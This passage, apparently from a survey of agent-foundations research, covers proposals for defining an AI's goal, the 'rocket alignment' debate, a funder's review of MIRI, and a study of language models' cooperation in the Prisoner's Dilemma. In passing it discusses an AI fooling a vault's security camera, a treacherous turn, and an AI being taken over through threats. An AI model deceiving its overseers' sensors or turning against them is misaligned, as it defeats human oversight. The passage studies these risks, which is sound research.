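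A commenter on *An argument against indirect normativity* agreed that a distant blackmailer might be able to take over an AI that was not designed to resist threats, and that nobody yet knew how to describe the right kind of resistance. The reply was that this problem is not specific to indirect normativity, since an AI with a directly written goal could face the same threats, and so could a causal decision theorist that met agents able to make credible commitments.

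Christiano thought his definition was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

In 2022 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake proposed a way to define a goal using a person's answers without modelling their brain. In this proposal, called question-answer counterfactual intervals, a real person receives a computer file containing a long string of random data and saves another file some days later. The mathematical goal identifies both files within a hypothesis about the universe and is defined by what the second would have contained if the first had contained a particular question.

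The person is then part of the process that leads from one file to the other. A string of 1,000 random bits has 2^1000 possible values, so it is very unlikely to appear anywhere else by accident. The definition of the goal can therefore include the string to identify the right place and time. An answer can include a new question for another interval. A thousand one-week intervals would provide about 19 years of thought, though each version of the person would work for only a week and have to rely on notes from the others. The final answer specifies what the AI should maximise.

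Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a similar way to build long reflection out of short periods. A person spends a few days on a question and can ask an oracle for their own considered judgement on any related question. To estimate the length of a flight, for example, they might ask about the weather and the crew's competence. Because the definition refers to itself, a person would cause the same contradiction as in the liar machine if they asked the oracle the original question and then gave the opposite answer.

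Leake's proposal still has the problems of Christiano's. The AI must still estimate answers that nobody will ever write. The random string may occur in backup copies, and another agent could deliberately reproduce it in a simulation where that agent controlled what came next. The ontological crisis also remains, because the AI has to find the file in whatever model of physics it has learned in order to replace the string with a question.

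The proposal belongs to a programme of "formal-goal alignment", which aims to write a goal entirely in mathematics and then build an AI that maximises it. Supporters say that current AI technologies do not yet pursue a coherent goal in this way.

### Learning goals from real people

Most later work on learned goals dropped the mathematical definition of a person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, a model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the system towards outputs the model scores highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this and several related methods still assume that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well. These methods still maximise a single number, but it comes from real people's quick judgements rather than from centuries of hypothetical thought.

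Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that one cannot infer people's goals from their behaviour without assumptions about how they are irrational. A driver who always takes the long, safe road may want safety and plan well, want danger and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and drive out of habit. All three explanations fit her behaviour, and choosing the simplest does not reliably identify the true one.

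Christiano kept the idea of extended reflection but gave up the model of a person in a box, which he later said had never been necessary. In 2018, he and his co-authors proposed a large tree of simulated copies of a person or small agent that solve a problem by dividing it into parts. Demski and Garrabrant object that the person would have to know how to divide the problem without setting off harmful computations. With so much computing power, the person might search for anything that scored well.

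Christiano also revised indirect normativity while working on how to get an AI to report what it knows. That work uses the example of an AI that guards a vault, whose plans people judge from predictions of what the security camera will show. A plan that fools the camera can look as good as one that stops a thief, so Christiano wanted the AI to answer questions about what would really happen.

In the revised definition, people in the real world, protected by their AI, pass the decision to slightly later versions of themselves, who do the same in turn. He made this change partly because an AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about the 2012 definition, and partly because hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions. With the revised definition, the AI would mostly have to make ordinary predictions about people and the near future.

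A critic answered that the chain might eventually lead to people in very unlikely futures, whom the AI would have no practical reason to predict well. Christiano himself raised another problem. People later in the chain might realise that something in their past had gone wrong, but if they reported it, the AI would choose a different future and they would never exist. They might therefore say that all was well, and he did not know how to prevent this.

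## Whether an AI can be aimed without solving these problems

Developers already train AI systems on people's judgements without a theory of logical counterfactuals or a way around the Löbian obstacle. Researchers disagree about whether the same approach could make a far more capable system pursue a chosen goal.

### The rocket argument

In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could not be aimed without solving these problems. The dialogue takes place in a world that has aircraft and simple rockets but has not discovered Newton's laws or calculus. One character, Alfonso, would reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and letting the pilot correct the course on the way. Beth, who works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", answers that nobody can plot a course to the Moon even for an imaginary rocket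 in a world without air, and that wind and weather only make the real task harder.

Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball on a perfectly round, airless Earth so that it keeps circling and returning to its starting point, which stands for the tiling problem. It also studies how to calculate a position from a changing acceleration, which stands for logical uncertainty. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a real spacecraft from a cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone able to land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannon problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

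Newton's laws give the answer in one line. Gravity has to bend the ball's path exactly as fast as the ground curves away, so the speed must be

v = √(gravity × Earth's radius) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second.

Alfonso could improve his aircraft for years without finding this formula, because they never fly fast enough for it to matter.

Beth does not expect mathematics to guarantee a landing. Under the best conditions, she would give a thoroughly understood plan about an 85 per cent chance of working. If a plan merely had no known flaw, she would put its chance near zero. She also suspects that steering fins stop working at great heights, in which case a pilot could make small corrections but could not turn back from a bad course.

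Demski and Garrabrant likewise want to remove confusion about how agents reason, and do not predict that machines will fail at the five-and-ten problem. *Safety engineering target selection and alignment theory*, which gives an earlier form of the rocket argument, explains that MIRI's reason for studying logical uncertainty was not that it foresaw a particular system failing for lack of a theory.

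### Errors, concepts and control

The dispute involves three separate claims:

- Real AI systems will make the errors that the idealised agents make.
- The errors show that researchers lack basic concepts for describing agents.
- Nobody can control the goal of a very capable AI without these concepts.

The rocket argument relies on the claims about missing concepts and control, not on the prediction that real systems will make these errors.

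There is fairly good evidence that concepts are missing. An agent that knows its whole universe can still take the $5 instead of the $10, and the chicken rule, which prevents this mistake, does not get an agent across the troll's bridge. Some failures may still come from the choice of tools, since Löb's theorem applies to proofs and a simple trial-and-error learner can cross the bridge safely. The choice of tools is less likely to explain the problems of logical uncertainty and counterfactuals, because any agent with limited time must guess the results of unfinished calculations, and any agent that chooses must consider actions it will not take.

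The claim about control has less support, and the rocket analogy mostly assumes it. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* accepts that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but points out that engineers had to solve many other problems. One reader of the dialogue noted that a theory of motion helps because the destination is known, whereas a theory of how agents reason does not specify what people want.

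Another reader observed that people landed on the Moon on the first crewed attempt, after practising on easier problems, and hoped that AI developers could do the same. Others replied that the dialogue leaves out MIRI's main reason for doing the theory first. MIRI fears that the first failure of a sufficiently powerful AI could be irreversible, whereas a failed launch destroys only one rocket.

Researchers also disagree about how much theory is needed to control an AI. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* distinguishes several arguments for this research, which it calls by MIRI's term "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD). A modest argument is that clearer concepts would help engineers predict, detect and fix faults, even without exact equations. A more ambitious one is that researchers could find a precise theory and use it to build an agent they understood. The ambitious argument fails if intelligence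 has no compact theory, but the modest one might still hold.

### A funder's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, reviewed this research before deciding on a grant to MIRI. MIRI chose five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and one concerned how a program can reason about programs like itself. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed some of the papers. Daniel Dewey, who had proposed the observation-utility agent and by then worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.

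The reviewers generally found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The clear exception was the paper on programs that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable systems are built with deep learning, which makes this objection more pressing.

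Some advisers still thought versions of the research could have significant value. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy had considered $1.5 million a year for two years but recommended $500,000, and it called its judgement of the research's relevance particularly tentative.

The review is weaker evidence about MIRI's progress because MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the work was good. MIRI's work on logical inductors was also still unpublished and received no outside review. Open Philanthropy later increased its general support for MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records $2,652,500 over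 two years from 2019.

In 2017 Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10 per cent chance once he allowed for other research. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI to design a real system or fix its faults. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker kind of usefulness.

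Soares answered that basic theory often helps engineers choose the right tools, even if they never build the ideal system it describes. Machine-learning researchers use Bayesian probability this way, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be similarly useful.

He also warned that small early decisions can be hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this choice still causes security flaws. Soares thought a serious flaw in an AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to keep the system from working, or to leave its makers aware that it was misaligned but unable to correct it in a reasonable time.

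Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to follow from a series of steps that people endorsed. He relied partly on Christiano's argument that an AI needs only a rough idea of human wishes to know that people do not want it to kill them and would rather it asked before acting. If its first understanding is roughly right, it will keep asking, and people can correct its remaining mistakes.

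This answers the rocket argument only if people can still correct the AI when it becomes much more capable. Beth raises the corresponding doubt about the rocket's steering fins. Dewey thought earlier systems had a good chance of revealing some of the problems, but he conceded that a treacherous turn might come without such a warning.

### Leaving the reasoning to the machine

Some sceptics expect a capable learner to handle these problems without a theory from its designers. People estimate the results of unfinished calculations and choose between banknotes without knowing Löb's theorem, and a trained system might too.

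The usual reply distinguishes the reasoning that designers understand from the reasoning that training produces. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, understood its search through possible moves and its training method, but not how the trained network judged a position. A future AI's trained network might reason very well about mathematics and about itself without its makers knowing what goal the reasoning served. Soares gave this as a reason to study logical uncertainty. He thought that designers can't be sure a system's internal processes pursue the operators' objectives unless they understand how the system reasons.

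Training may also produce a way of making decisions that nobody chose. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* using the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is related to Newcomb's problem. They had nine language models play a single round and told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, sampling each decision ten times. The similarity scores in this test were not based on any measurement. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

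| Model | Behaviour as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated from some score between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of samples, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every score, cooperating slowly more often |

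Some models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would defect if the choices didn't match. Suppose a game pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and pays a lone cooperator 0. On these assumptions, cooperating is worth 2s at similarity s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own, as causal decision theory does, so it defected even at 100 per cent similarity.

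Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the players' written reasons. Self-interest was important at every score. Arguments that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96 per cent of cases. Concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. The players therefore seem to have cooperated largely out of self-interest.

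The models' behaviour also depended on details that should not matter. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores made of random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity.

Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably. Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors first reported this trend in 2025. The trend gives some support to the view that learners develop a decision theory by themselves. But an agent that follows evidential decision theory pays the blackmailer in the XOR blackmail problem, so a designer might not want the theory that a capable model comes to favour.

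These experiments show that several current models treat the choices of similar agents as linked to their own, and that models from different developers do so in different ways. None of the experiments tests whether language models accept spurious proofs.

### A theory without experiments

Alex Altair defended agent foundations, the field he works in, in an August 2025 LessWrong post that called it "not really math, not really science". The field studies agents, which are part of the real world, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and researchers are still looking for the right mathematical objects to study. Altair could not think of an experiment that would help with his current work. The powerful agents that concern him do not exist yet, and he believes that people already have the information they need but do not understand it. He compared the field to the theory of computation,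 much of which came before modern computers.

A commenter on LessWrong who does not work in AI safety replied that people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the many that did not. Without experiments, a researcher can keep proving correct theorems about the wrong thing. The commenter suggested testing theories of agency on people and existing AI models, and doubted that a theory that explains neither would apply to the first powerful AI. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, a branch of physics that critics say lacks testable predictions.

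Altair answered that he intended to apply and test his theory, but that after three years of work he did not have one yet. Another defender listed concepts that came from abstract thought, including Turing machines and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The first commenter objected that scientists had then checked such ideas against experiments. Altair's own example was Alan Turing, who he thought had developed his theory to build better computers. But two readers pointed out that Turing's practical work came later, and one recalled that Turing had been trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics.

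A few results connect the theory with working systems. Cole Wyeth, who helped extend the work on reflective oracles, predicted that language models could approximate the Solomonoff prior, AIXI's weighting of hypotheses by simplicity, without special training. He reports that they do this reasonably well, though he calls the evidence very loose. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares ordinary learning agents with agents based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions instead of one and prepares for the worst of them. The paper also argues that causal and evidential decision theory both misdescribe the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. These results count against the claim that the theory can never be tested by experiment, but they do not show that it helps control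 an AI's goal.

Part of the disagreement is about what kind of subject intelligence is. The researcher Richard Ngo once argued that it may be more like the study of what makes people happy or companies succeed than like the study of planetary orbits, which follow simple laws. In such subjects, people learn more from trial and error than from elegant equations. By 2025 he had changed his mind and wrote in the same discussion that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

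### What the researchers did next

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it had begun new lines of research and would keep most of the results private. It still described its purpose as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think clearly about a subject. In December 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. This judgement did not cover agent foundations, which Demski and Garrabrant continued to study.

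In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. The change supports the criticism that the programme was progressing too slowly, but not the criticism that its problems were unimportant, because MIRI still believed that nobody knew how to aim a very capable AI.

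Demski continued the theoretical work but changed its subject. An earlier project description in *Abram Demski*, from the AI safety training programme MATS, begins with the question of when an agent can trust itself and states a preference for applicants who know updateless decision theory. According to the description current in 2026, he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory so that he can model something closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. He now uses one logical inductor to represent people's scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI's progress, and asks when the first should trust the second. For example, people would fully trust an AI on some question if they adopted its probability for an answer as soon as they learned it.

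In the new model, agents update on their observations, so Demski can set aside the problem of choosing an updateless agent's prior. He still aims to find explicit assumptions under which trust is justified. He argues that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for its safety, and that arguments for both danger and safety are still highly informal.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had to imagine an AI that built its successor, but Sakana AI's coding agent now rewrites its own code. As AI systems do more of this work, their makers increasingly have to decide how far to rely on it. This strengthens the case for studying trust in successors, but not for studying it through formal proofs, since that agent doesn't use them. An AI's skill at this work also doesn't show whether it would try to pass on its goals, or whether those are the goals its makers intend.
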